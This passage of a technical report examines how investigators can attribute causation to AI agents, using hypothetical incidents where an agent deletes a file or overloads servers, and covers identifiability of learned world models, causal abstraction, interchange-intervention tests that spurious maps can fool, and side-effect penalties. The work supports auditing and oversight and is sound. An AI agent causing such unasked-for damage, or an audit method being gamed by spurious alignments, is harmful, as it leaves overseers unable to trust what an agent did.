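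| every apt model | "The agent's deletion caused the loss, because every apt model has to include R, and it is a cause in all that do." | one apt model in which it isn't a cause |
| relative to a modal profile | "Given that the script could have failed, the agent's deletion caused the loss." | a demonstration that this doesn't follow from the possibilities named |
| the same in every correct model | "The agent's deletion caused the loss, and a model that implies otherwise is incorrect." | a correct model in which it isn't a cause |
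| objective effects, practical verdict | "With the script stopped, the file's survival depended on the agent. We call the deletion the cause because we are deciding who should pay." | an experiment with a different result, or a better account of what the decision is for |

Verdicts that name a model or a profile are the easiest to defend, but they leave more for the reader to decide. An insurer who reads "given that the script could have failed" still has to decide whether that possibility matters for the claim. A verdict said to hold in every correct model leaves the insurer nothing to decide, but a single overlooked backup could make it false.

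For most investigations, it seems best to name the model, the version of the definition and the facts held fixed, and to say which of those facts the company could have changed. A reader can check these statements without deciding whether causation is objective. If a court insists on one answer, the investigator can ask the court to say first which possibilities count. For the sales report and the backup, the investigator would ask whether the company could have let the agent run two jobs.

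## Finding out whether a learned world model has determinate variables

The company and the investigator disagreed about which model to use, but both could say what A, S, R and D stood for. An agent that learns its own world model ends up with variables that nobody defined. Before using such a model to say what the agent caused, an investigator has to find out whether training determined what its variables are.

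### How a learned model gets its variables

A typical learned world model has an encoder and a transition model. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image or a directory listing, into a list of numbers called the latent state. The transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Some models also have a decoder, which turns the predicted state into an observation.

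Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, combine these parts into a general definition. In their example, a robot works at a table with a red block and a blue block. From an image x, the robot infers a state r, which lists each object's attributes and the relations between objects, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. An action a changes the state to r′, which produces the next image x′. The model's prediction averages over all the states that might be involved:

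p(x′ | x, a) = ∫∫ p(x′ | r′) p(r′ | r, a) p(r | x) dr dr′

The definition also includes a utility function, which scores actions and states against the robot's goal. The training data contain images and actions but no states, so they provide a test of the prediction as a whole but not of the states used to make it.

Suppose a model with latent state z predicts perfectly, and let φ be any invertible function. A second model can use φ(z) as its latent state. To make a prediction, it undoes φ, applies the first model's transition and applies φ again. The two models always predict the same observations, so no test of prediction can show which one has the right variables. In a robotics example from *CausalWAM* (2026), a model can generate a robot's movements from variables that also carry information about the tablecloth, which has no influence on the movements, and still fit the demonstrations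 equally well.

Variables that we observe directly have a milder form of the same problem, since we at least know which measurements we started with. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) notes that we could replace two measurements x1 and x2 with x1 and x1/x2, and constructs a process whose causal graph depends on such a choice.

### Grades of identifiability

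Latent variables are identifiable if the data and assumptions fix them, up to a stated class of transformations. Kori and Russo call a class of models identifiable up to an equivalence if any two models in the class that imply the same data are equivalent. They think exact equality is rarely the right goal. Two models might store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots and still make the same predictions and decisions.

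In the table, z is the true latent state and ẑ is the learned one.

| Identifiable up to | Relation between the two | What is settled | Do we know which variables an action changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| an invertible map | ẑ = φ(z) | which states differ from each other | no |
| a linear map | ẑ = Hz + c, where H has an inverse | also which states lie on a straight line | no |
| a rotation (or reflection) | ẑ = Qz, where Q preserves lengths | also distances and angles | no |
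| a permutation with rescaling | each ẑ_i is one z_j times a constant | also which coordinate goes with which variable, apart from names and units | yes |

Some theorems allow a separate invertible map on each variable in addition to the permutation. These maps may stretch a variable's scale unevenly, but they don't mix variables, so we can still tell which ones an action changed. Working out what a variable means in human terms is a separate problem that none of these grades solves.

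### The classical impossibility result

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the older problem of recovering unknown sources from observed mixtures of them, assuming the sources are statistically independent. If the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the sources are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) credits this result to a 1994 paper by Comon.

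If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the impossibility result to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. With two observed quantities x1 and x2, it works like this:

- Let y1 be the share of cases that have a smaller x1.
- Let y2 be the share of cases with the same x1 that have a smaller x2.

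Both y1 and y2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they are independent whatever the true sources were. A search for independent variables could therefore stop at y1 and y2, although each may be a mixture of the sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that starting with x2 instead gives a different solution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes another family of false solutions, which mix the true sources in a way that leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Rotating independent Gaussian variables of equal variance is a simple example.

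Later theorems avoid the impossibility result by adding assumptions, for instance about how the sources change over time, how they affect the observations, or what interventions do.

### What a rotation does to a causal verdict

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Let z1 be the cup's position and z2 the knife's, measured from where they start. Suppose that the robot's model has learned these coordinates instead, which are the true ones rotated by 45 degrees:

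u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

The table compares pushing the cup with sliding a tray on which both objects stand.

| Action | Change in z1 | Change in z2 | Change in u1 | Change in u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push the cup by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| slide the tray by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

In the true coordinates, pushing the cup changes one variable and sliding the tray changes two. In the rotated coordinates, pushing the cup changes two and sliding the tray changes one. Pushing the cup causes the second variable to have its value if that variable is u2, but not if it is z2. If training identifies the state only up to a rotation, the second variable could be either, so the question of whether pushing the cup caused its value has no fixed answer.

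Papineau's independence test can't settle it either. If z1 and z2 are independent and have the same Gaussian distribution, so do u1 and u2.

Two models that predict correctly will give the same but-for verdict about something outside the latent state, whatever coordinates they use. For example, they will agree on whether the knife would have fallen off the table without the robot's action. The choice of coordinates can change the verdict when a definition of causation holds part of the state fixed, as the Halpern–Pearl definition does in cases of preemption.

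Take the file model in which K records whether the agent's command removes the file and R whether the script does, with D = K or R. Holding R at 0 showed that the agent's command was a cause of the loss. Now rotate K and R in the same way:

u1 = (K + R)/√2

u2 = (R − K)/√2

| | K | R | u1 | u2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what happened | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| without the agent's command | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
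| with neither program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The file is gone whenever u1 is at least 0.71, whatever u2 is. Without the command, u1 would still have been 0.71, so the file would still be gone, and holding u1 or u2 at its actual value doesn't change that. The rotated model predicts exactly the same losses, but under the modified version the command is no longer a cause on its own. To imagine the script doing nothing, we need a coordinate that represents only R.

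Yes-or-no variables aren't Gaussian, so the theorems below don't imply that training would produce this particular rotation. The example shows only how a rotation would affect the verdict.

### Recovering the state up to a rotation

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) gives conditions under which a rotation is the only ambiguity left. LeJEPA trains an encoder without a decoder. It makes the latent states of related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, as similar as possible. It also requires the latent states as a whole to have a standard Gaussian distribution, which prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same state.

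The theorem assumes that the true latent variables are independent, that each has a standard Gaussian distribution and that each changes from one observation to the next according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much carries over. The learned state must also have as many coordinates as the true one. Under these assumptions, the encoders that do best on LeJEPA's objective are exactly those for which ẑ = Qz.

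The proof depends on how predictable different features are. We can split any learned coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If their shares of the variance are w1, w2, w3 and so on, the correlation between the coordinate's values in two related observations is

w1ρ + w2ρ² + w3ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one about 0.73. Since LeJEPA rewards high correlations, any curvature lowers the score. Rotating all the coordinates together doesn't change the score.

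Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear result. If training in a Gaussian world falls slightly short of the optimum, the error is correspondingly small.

In simulations that scrambled known Gaussian latents, a linear readout of the learned latents recovered more than 99.9% of the variation in the true ones (R² above 0.999) with up to 2,048 latents. With 4,096, R² fell to 0.66, but larger training batches brought it back to 0.999.

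The results were less encouraging for a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the researchers drew joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes, R² reached 0.95. When they used the movements of a trained policy instead, the total R² never exceeded 0.5, though readouts of the individual joints reached 0.80 and 0.78 at one spacing between frames. Both cases used the same kind of arm and camera images and differed only in the distribution of movements. An agent that learns from its own purposeful behaviour has data like the trained policy's.

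Another of their theorems helps explain why an agent may never need determinate variables. If the cost of a plan depends only on distances, as when the agent tries to get as close as possible to a goal state, planning in rotated coordinates gives the same plans at the same cost. An agent can therefore plan perfectly with a model that doesn't determine which variables the agent's actions change. The instruction to leave the knife alone is different because it refers to one particular variable.

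### Recovering what the actions do

Klindt and colleagues' theorem covers the state but not the effects of actions. In July 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extended it to worlds in which the next state depends on the action:

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ

Here A and B are matrices and ξ is Gaussian noise. Their theorem shows that the state and the average effect of each action can be identified up to one rotation shared by both. The theorem has two main conditions.

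One condition concerns how predictable the state is. The variance of the next state consists of a part that the current state and action predict and a part due to noise. The predictable share in the least predictable direction must be greater than the square of the share in the most predictable one. If the largest share is 0.6, for example, the smallest must be above 0.36. Otherwise, a curved feature built from the most predictable directions might be easier to predict than one of the true variables, and the encoder might learn that feature instead.

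The other condition matters more for causal claims. The policy that collected the data must sometimes take different actions in the same state, and these differences must cover every direction in which actions can vary. Suppose that z′ = αz + βa plus noise, and that the policy always chooses a = z. The next state is then (α + β)z on average, so the data determine only the sum of α and β. A model with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, in which the action affects the next state, and a model with α = 0.8 and β = 0, in which it has no effect, both predict 0.8z and fit the data equally well. The data therefore can't settle even a simple but-for claim about the action.

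A little variation in the policy's actions is enough in theory but can leave large errors in practice. Suppose the actions have a standard deviation of σ around the values predicted from the state alone. Zhang and colleagues construct models whose error is δ on the policy's own actions but δ/σ² on a wider range of actions with a standard deviation of 1. If σ is 0.1, the error is 100 times as large. Not every model does this badly, but the training data do little to rule out those that do.

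The researchers tested this with two-dimensional states and actions, four ways of scrambling the observations and 100,000 recorded steps per run. When σ was 0, the model predicted the results of the policy's own actions accurately but those of other actions badly. As σ increased, its predictions for other actions improved, and plans made with the model improved too. The planning errors almost disappeared when the actions varied freely.

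An investigator may want to know what would have happened if the agent had not deleted the file, but the agent may never have taken that alternative action in that situation. A model's accuracy on the agent's ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that it can correctly predict what would have followed.

### Recovering individual variables

In an October 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues find the individual variables of a state that is already known up to a rotation. No statistic of Gaussian latents can detect a rotation, so their method, DSReg, uses the way the observations depend on the latents.

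A latent's footprint is the set of observed values it affects. In an image, the positions of the cup and the knife affect different pixels, while a rotated coordinate that mixes the two positions affects both sets. DSReg therefore estimates, around many sample points, how the observations change with each learned coordinate, then looks for the rotation that makes this dependence as sparse as possible. It needs no labels or decoder.

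The theorem says that the sparsest rotation recovers every latent, up to order and sign, if two conditions hold:

- **Structural diversity.** No two latents have the same footprint. One footprint may contain another, as when the lighting affects every pixel and the cup affects only some.
- **No cancellation.** The effects of different latents on an observed value never cancel out in a fixed combination. This excludes observations that are exactly linear in several latents, but in the paper's tests a modest nonlinear component was enough to restore recovery.

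To measure success, Zheng and colleagues pair each learned coordinate with one true latent, choose the pairing that fits best and average the absolute correlations. If this average, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1, every latent has its own coordinate.

| Test images | True latents | MCC before DSReg | MCC after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| coloured regions of varying brightness | 8 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
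| coloured objects moving along lanes | 8 | 0.591 | 0.961 |

On 3DShapes, an external image dataset, the average rose from 0.640 to 0.921. A linear readout could extract the same amount of information as before, because a rotation loses none. But simple modules limited to a few coordinates worked better. In one control task, their error fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

When two latents had identical footprints, the method found the plane they span but couldn't separate them. The file incident would have this problem if the model's only observations were directory listings, because K and R both affect a single entry in the listing, in the same way. An audit log that names the program behind each deletion would give them different footprints. An investigator building the model by hand would look for much the same evidence.

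DSReg's variables need not be ones that somebody can change separately. If the cup and the knife were glued to the tray, they would still occupy different pixels, so DSReg would still give each its own coordinate. The images don't show whether we should hold one fixed while moving the other, because that depends on what could have happened. Zheng and colleagues have so far tested the method only on simulated or rendered data.

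### What interventions add

Interventions can determine the rotation more directly. If an experimenter moves the cup and the knife one at a time, each kind of move shifts the rotated model's latent state in a different direction. Aligning the axes with those two directions recovers z1 and z2, up to order, sign and scale. Causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover causal variables from raw observations, relies heavily on such experiments.

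The experimenter has to know what each intervention changed. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) notes that if the targets are completely unknown, the same experiment might count as an intervention on entirely different variables in models that fit equally well. An experimenter who can slide the tray or push the two objects equally far in opposite directions, and who assumes that each of these changes a single variable, would arrive at u1 and u2. The experimenter needs a reason besides the data from an intervention to think that it changed only one variable.

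Even observations from before and after an intervention may not be enough to determine a model's variables. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) constructs two models whose variables are positions on a circle. In one model the first variable affects the second, and in the other there is no effect between them, yet both models imply the same pairs of observations.

An agent's own actions can sometimes serve as the interventions. *IADD-TR* (2026) proves that latents are identifiable up to a permutation and a separate invertible map for each, if their distributions vary enough across combinations of state and action. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses a result that gives the same degree of identifiability for models in which each new latent depends on only a few of the previous latents and actions.

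However, a prediction that depends on an action isn't automatically a prediction about an intervention. Kori and Russo list what else it takes:

- The outcome recorded after an action must be the one that would have followed if someone had set that action from outside.
- Every action must have some chance of occurring in every relevant state.
- The actions must be random, or else nothing outside the model's state may influence both the action and the outcome.

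The last condition fails, for instance, if an administrator retiring a server tells an agent to delete the server's files and also switches off the backups. A model that doesn't represent the administrator's plan may learn that files the agent deletes are never restored, and attribute this to the agent.

For some purposes, an investigator doesn't need a full set of variables. *SplitJEPA* (2026) separates the latent state into a block that stays the same across related observations and a block that may change, but the coordinates within each block remain mixed. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can separate the latents that matter for a task from the rest without interventions. With such a guarantee, an investigator could say that an agent changed something in a block, but not which variable.

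### Assumptions that deployed agents are likely to break

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) assumes that observations reveal the whole state, meaning that different latent states always produce different observations, because the problem is otherwise ill-posed. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) proves that when this assumption fails, a model that predicts from images alone has to make the same prediction for two states that look identical, so it is wrong about at least one if their futures look different. More data of the same kind can't help. For example, the directory listing at 08:59 is the same whether or not the script is on the schedule. An agent that had read the schedule earlier could do better, but only if its model kept that information.

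**The records need to contain varied actions.** *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that most video from the web shows what happened without recording which action caused it. A deployed agent's logs do record its actions, but a competent agent usually acts for reasons, so its actions may vary little in a given state. Random actions would add variation, but people are unlikely to allow harmful ones, such as deleting production databases.

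Klindt and colleagues' theorem assumes a simple, stable world, with independent Gaussian latents whose distribution doesn't change. DSReg starts from the same theorem. A company's computer systems don't meet these assumptions, because they contain many yes-or-no facts that depend on one another, and they change with every software update. *CausalWAM* raises similar doubts about robotics, where the next state may depend on more than the current one and controlled interventions may be too expensive or impossible.

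Many agents run on large language models, which may have no separate latent state. Any world model they have is spread across their internal activations. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite these activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that these networks don't guarantee that the features are unique. Methods with such guarantees typically handled dozens or hundreds of concepts, while a language model may need tens of thousands. The paper's method is designed for larger numbers and identifies features up to permutation and scaling, but it assumes that the activations are a linear mixture of the concepts and that the concepts influence one another only sparsely and linearly.

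Size may be the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. DSReg ran with 8,192 latents on a single graphics processor, using synthetic data that met its conditions, although recovery declined gradually as the number of latents grew. More computing power seems less likely to reveal a schedule that the agent never observed or the effects of an action it never took.

### Checks on a trained model

Someone with access to an agent's world model can look for these problems without knowing the true variables.

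1. Train the model several times with different random seeds. Run every copy on the same new observations and compare their latent states in two ways: how well a linear map predicts one copy's whole state from another's, and how well individual coordinates match one to one, measured by MCC.
2. Predict the agent's actions from the latent state and see how much variation is left over. If there is almost none in some direction, don't rely on the model for what other actions would have done.
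3. In a sandbox, restore the same state many times, choose actions at random and compare the results with the model's predictions. Include doing nothing among the actions.
4. Look for situations that give the model the same input but turn out differently after the same action. They may point to a missing variable, such as the script's schedule.
5. Rotate the latent state at random, adjust the transition model to match and work out the causal verdict again.

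For the first check, the combination of the two scores matters more than either alone.

| Linear prediction | One-to-one match | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | training settles on the same individual variables each time |
| good | poor | the copies share a state but mix its variables differently |
| poor | poor | the copies keep different information or are related by a curved map |

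The one-to-one score needs a baseline that accounts for the number of latents. If one copy is an exact rotation of another and there are only two independent latents of equal variance, the best pairing gives an MCC of at least 0.71, which is the score at the worst-case rotation of 45 degrees. With thousands of latents, a random rotation gives a score close to 0.

*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses such a baseline. It compares the latents from ten seeds (45 pairs) and reports an average MCC of 0.806 for a method that learns from data divided into regimes. The average was still about 0.60 with shuffled regime labels and 0.66 with a single regime, so an MCC of 0.6 would not have been evidence that the regimes helped to fix the variables.

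Agreement between seeds can also be misleading. In the example where the policy always chose a = z, the data fixed only the sum α + β = 0.8. A training method that favors small coefficients would produce α = β = 0.4 with every seed, even if the true values were 0.5 and 0.3, so the copies would all agree on the wrong effect for the action. Only data with different actions in the same state, as in the third check, would reveal the error.

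If the verdict changes in the fifth check, it depends on coordinates that training may not have determined. The investigator can still make a but-for claim about something observable, such as whether the file would have existed at 10:00, and test it in the sandbox. To claim that the agent changed a particular latent variable, the investigator also needs a reason to think that the variable isn't just one of many equally good mixtures.

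## Translating learned variables into human ones

Even if training has determined an agent's latent variables, a court can do little with the finding that the agent changed latent 212. To reach a verdict about files and servers, an investigator needs to map the agent's internal variables to a few human ones. The mapping must also preserve cause-and-effect relationships, and causal abstraction is the theory of when it does.

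### Two routes to the same result

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) compare a detailed model, M_L, with a coarse one, M_H. A state of a model gives a value to each of its endogenous variables. A map τ turns each state of M_L into a state of M_H, and every state of M_H must come from at least one state of M_L.

The map τ also determines which detailed interventions match coarse ones. Fixing some of the detailed variables leaves a set of detailed states possible. If τ maps that set onto exactly the states that some coarse intervention leaves possible, the two interventions match. Otherwise the detailed intervention has no coarse counterpart.

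The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if two routes always lead to the same coarse state:

- Intervene in the detailed model, work out what happens and translate the result.
- Translate the intervention and the context, then work out what happens in the coarse model.

In symbols, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here M(u, i) is the state that model M reaches, ω gives the matching coarse intervention, and τ_U translates contexts. The modeller must specify which interventions are allowed.

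In constructive abstraction, the most common kind, each coarse variable has its own group of detailed variables, and some detailed variables may belong to no group. The groups matter because they show where each coarse variable is in the detailed model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all matching interventions without our knowing this.

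### A translation that works and one that fails

Suppose an agent sends X1 requests through one connection and X2 through another, where X1 and X2 are each between 0 and 200. An investigator wants to use only two variables, the total N = X1 + X2 and F, which is 1 if a server fails.

If both connections lead to the same server, which fails when it gets more than 50 requests, the coarse rule "F = 1 if N is more than 50" is exact. Suppose instead that each connection leads to its own server with the same limit, and F is 1 if either server fails.

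| X1 and X2 | N | One shared server | Two servers | Coarse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 40 | no failure | no failure | no failure |
| 30 and 30 | 60 | failure | no failure | failure |
| 60 and 0 | 60 | failure | failure | failure |

With two servers, the last two rows have the same total but different effects. Any rule based on N must give the same answer for both rows, since N is 60 in each, so it must be wrong about one of them. Beckers and Halpern warn against merging variables into a sum in such cases. The larger of X1 and X2 would work as a coarse variable here, but then the investigator has to talk about the busier server instead of the total.

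Setting X1 alone to 30 has no counterpart in the coarse model, because N still depends on X2. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) therefore excludes interventions on only part of a merged variable. This exclusion can change which events are judged to be actual causes.

### Measuring the error of an approximate translation

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, hold that coarse models in science are generally only approximate. Their example is a model of how winds over the Pacific produce El Niño, which predicts sea temperatures roughly but not exactly. They measure the error like this:

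1. Choose a distance between coarse states.
2. For every allowed intervention and context, follow both routes and measure the distance between the results.
3. Take the largest distance, using the translation of contexts that makes it smallest.

If the result is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α. An error of 0 means the abstraction is exact.

For the two servers, let the distance be 1 if the coarse model is wrong about the failure and 0 if it is right. Every rule based on N then has an error of 1, however rarely it is wrong. Beckers and colleagues also define an average error, which accounts for how people or machines usually carry out a coarse intervention. For example, when we set a room to 70°F, we can ignore the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest.

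Suppose the agent splits its requests evenly between the two servers 90% of the time and sends them all to one server the other 10%. With 51 to 100 requests, an even split overloads neither server, but sending everything to one overloads it. In that range, the rule "fails above 50" is wrong 90% of the time, while the rule "fails above 100" is wrong 10% of the time. The second rule's average error is no higher at any other total.

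A small average error is useful for planning, but a verdict about an actual cause concerns one run. If the agent sent 60 requests to one server and the server failed, the better rule is wrong about the incident under investigation. The choice of distance can also hide errors. Beckers and colleagues let the user choose it, and the user may give a variable no weight, so an investigator should choose the distance before seeing the results.

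### Testing a translation by swapping internal values

Interpretability researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network carries out a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a task in which the input is two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables:

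- B1 is 1 if the first two objects are the same.
- B2 is 1 if the last two objects are the same.

The answer is yes if B1 = B2.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two hidden units together represent B1, which is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 if they differ. The numbers x1 and x2 stand for these objects. One unit computes x1 − x2, the other computes x2 − x1, and each replaces a negative result with 0. Both units are therefore 0 if the objects are the same, and one of them is positive if they differ. For example, if x1 and x2 are both 3, the units are 0 and 0, so B1 = 1. If x1 is 3 and x2 is 7, the units are 0 and 4, so B1 = 0.

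To test this translation, a researcher runs the network on a base input, such as 3, 3, 5, 5, and a source input, such as 3, 7, 5, 5. The researcher then copies the two units' values from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. In the algorithm, this swap corresponds to changing B1 from 1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1, so the network's answer should change from yes to no. The swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

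Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search learns a rotation of a layer's activations and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no grouping of individual neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation revealed a match.

An investigator could use the same method to look for R, the variable for whether the script deletes the file, in an agent's world model. In the base run, the agent leaves the file alone and the script is scheduled, so the model should predict that the file will be gone. In the source run, there is no script. If copying the supposed coordinates for R from the source run into the base run makes the model predict that the file will survive, those coordinates behave as R should in this case. The swap also performs the intervention that the Halpern–Pearl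 definition needed, with both A and R at 0.

### A flexible map can find almost any algorithm

The main objection to these tests is that a good score may be due to the map and not the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

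- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, such a map can recover the input from a layer's activations, calculate B1 itself and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network give the required answer, so the map itself has carried out the algorithm.

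In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found good alignments even with networks that couldn't solve the task. The language models' task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name.

| Network | Map | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| small untrained network, comparing pairs | non-linear | over 80% |
| untrained language models with 31 to 410 million parameters | non-linear | 100% |
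| the 410-million-parameter model throughout training | non-linear, eight layers | close to 100% at every stage |
| the same model, fully trained | linear | close to 100% |

The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, so the non-linear map's success before then can't show how the model solved it. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model.

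Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. On their minimal definition, a network implements every algorithm that we can find in it using some map, because the map lets us control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and that an arbitrary map is unlikely to help with that. One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data.

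However, restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. A swap then changes the output as predicted, even though the network never uses the connection. They made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English verbs do not agree with their subjects in gender.

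Their other example could easily mislead a researcher. People carry a 1 from the ones column when they add 27 and 64, but not when they add 18 and 11. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional space in the language model Llama 3.1 8B where swaps had this kind of effect. But removing that space lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model didn't rely on the space.

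The same thing could happen with R. An investigator might find coordinates that track the script's schedule, combine them with a direction that changes the prediction about the file, and conclude that the agent's model represents the script's deletion. The verdict about the agent's deletion would then depend on a mechanism that the map created. Before relying on R, the investigator should repeat the swaps with new files and scripts, run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and check whether removing the coordinates worsens the model's ordinary predictions.

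### Causes that carry over from a coarse model

A correct translation leaves open whether actual causes are the same at both levels. Beckers and Halpern left actual causation across models for future work. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) note that earlier work on abstraction had not related the actual causes in an abstract model to those in the detailed one. But part of the answer follows from the definitions.

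Suppose an agent's internal model has separate variables for whether the agent sends the delete command (A1) and whether it confirms it (A2). The agent deletes the file only if it does both:

R = S and not (A1 and A2)

D = (A1 and A2) or R

If we replace A1 and A2 with a single variable A, for "the agent deletes the file", we get the usual four-variable model, in which A = 1 is a cause of the loss. In the detailed model, if we hold R at 0 and change only A1, the file survives. A1 = 1 is therefore a cause, and so is A2 = 1.

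Under the modified version of the definition, a cause in a coarse model always corresponds to one in the detailed model, provided that the abstraction is exact and constructive and that we may set any whole group of variables. The argument has three steps:

1. If a coarse event is a cause, changing it prevents the outcome while certain other coarse variables keep their actual values.
2. In the detailed model, keep the groups behind those other variables at their actual values, and give the event's own group any values that translate into the change. The two routes agree, so this also prevents the outcome.
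3. Remove any parts of the group that don't need to change. What remains is a cause in the detailed model.

The detailed cause may still be joint. If the agent sends 60 requests through each of two connections to one shared server, the total, N = 120, is a cause of the failure. Neither connection's 60 requests are a cause on their own, because the other 60 would have been enough to produce the failure.

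The updated version gives no such guarantee. In the bodyguard example, the antidote was a cause until the model included a variable for whether it neutralised any poison. Removing that variable is an exact abstraction, so the antidote is a cause in the coarse model but not in the detailed one.

When a coarse model is an approximate abstraction of a detailed one, a but-for verdict in the coarse model also holds in the detailed model if the error is small enough. Suppose the outcome is an outage of more than 10 hours, and the coarse model predicts an outage of 2 hours without the agent's action. If its error is at most 5 hours, the detailed model predicts at most 7 hours, and the action is still a but-for cause. If the error can be as large as 9 hours, the detailed model could predict up to 11 hours, so the action might not be a but-for cause.

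### A merged variable that hides the backup

Causes in the detailed model can disappear from the coarse one. Suppose the agent's model stores R and D in a single block, and the investigator translates the whole block as "the file is gone at 10:00". The coarse model then has only A, S and D.

| | Detailed model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | R = S and not A; D = A or R | D = A or S |
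| Can we hold the script's inaction fixed? | yes, by setting R to 0 | no, because R is only part of a block |
| The agent's deletion, under the modified version | a cause | only part of a cause, together with the script's being scheduled |

This abstraction is exact because both routes lead to the same result whatever we do to A, S or the whole block. Swapping whole blocks could therefore give a perfect score without revealing that the translation had hidden the preempted backup. To find the backup, the investigator has to look inside the block for coordinates that could serve as R.

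Under the modified version, then, finding a cause in an exact coarse model is good evidence of a cause in the detailed one, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour's search method has a similar asymmetry, although it simplifies a system by changing which of its possible runs the search considers. It works with the original version of the definition in two stages:

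- It uses a model with fewer runs than the real system to look for one in which neither the cause nor the effect occurs. Any such run is also possible in the real system.
- It uses a model with extra runs to check that the cause is sufficient. If this holds for the larger set of runs, it holds for the real ones.

Every cause the method finds is provably real, but the method may miss some. If it finds none, it makes the models more detailed and tries again. In tests on simulated systems, including an F-16 autopilot, it was several orders of magnitude faster than searching the full model. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) extends the approach to systems that involve chance, where a cause has to make its effect more probable.

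All these guarantees relate one model to another, not to the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs an abstraction that turns a model that predicts the effects of interventions correctly into one that predicts them incorrectly. After translating an agent's model into human terms, an investigator should therefore also test the decisive intervention in a sandbox, for example by stopping both the agent and the script and checking whether the file survives.

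## Measuring an agent's impact in specified and in learned variables

The definitions of causation identify the causes of a given outcome, such as a missing file. But an agent can also do damage that nobody thought to ask about. An impact measure gives a number for how much the agent has changed its environment compared with a baseline. Developers can subtract this number from the agent's reward in training or use it to score the agent in tests. Either way, the result depends on which changes count and how much each one adds to the number.

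### Distance from a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into a baseline state s′ and a distance d from it. At each step the agent receives

r(s(t), a(t)) − β · d(s(t+1); s′(t+1))

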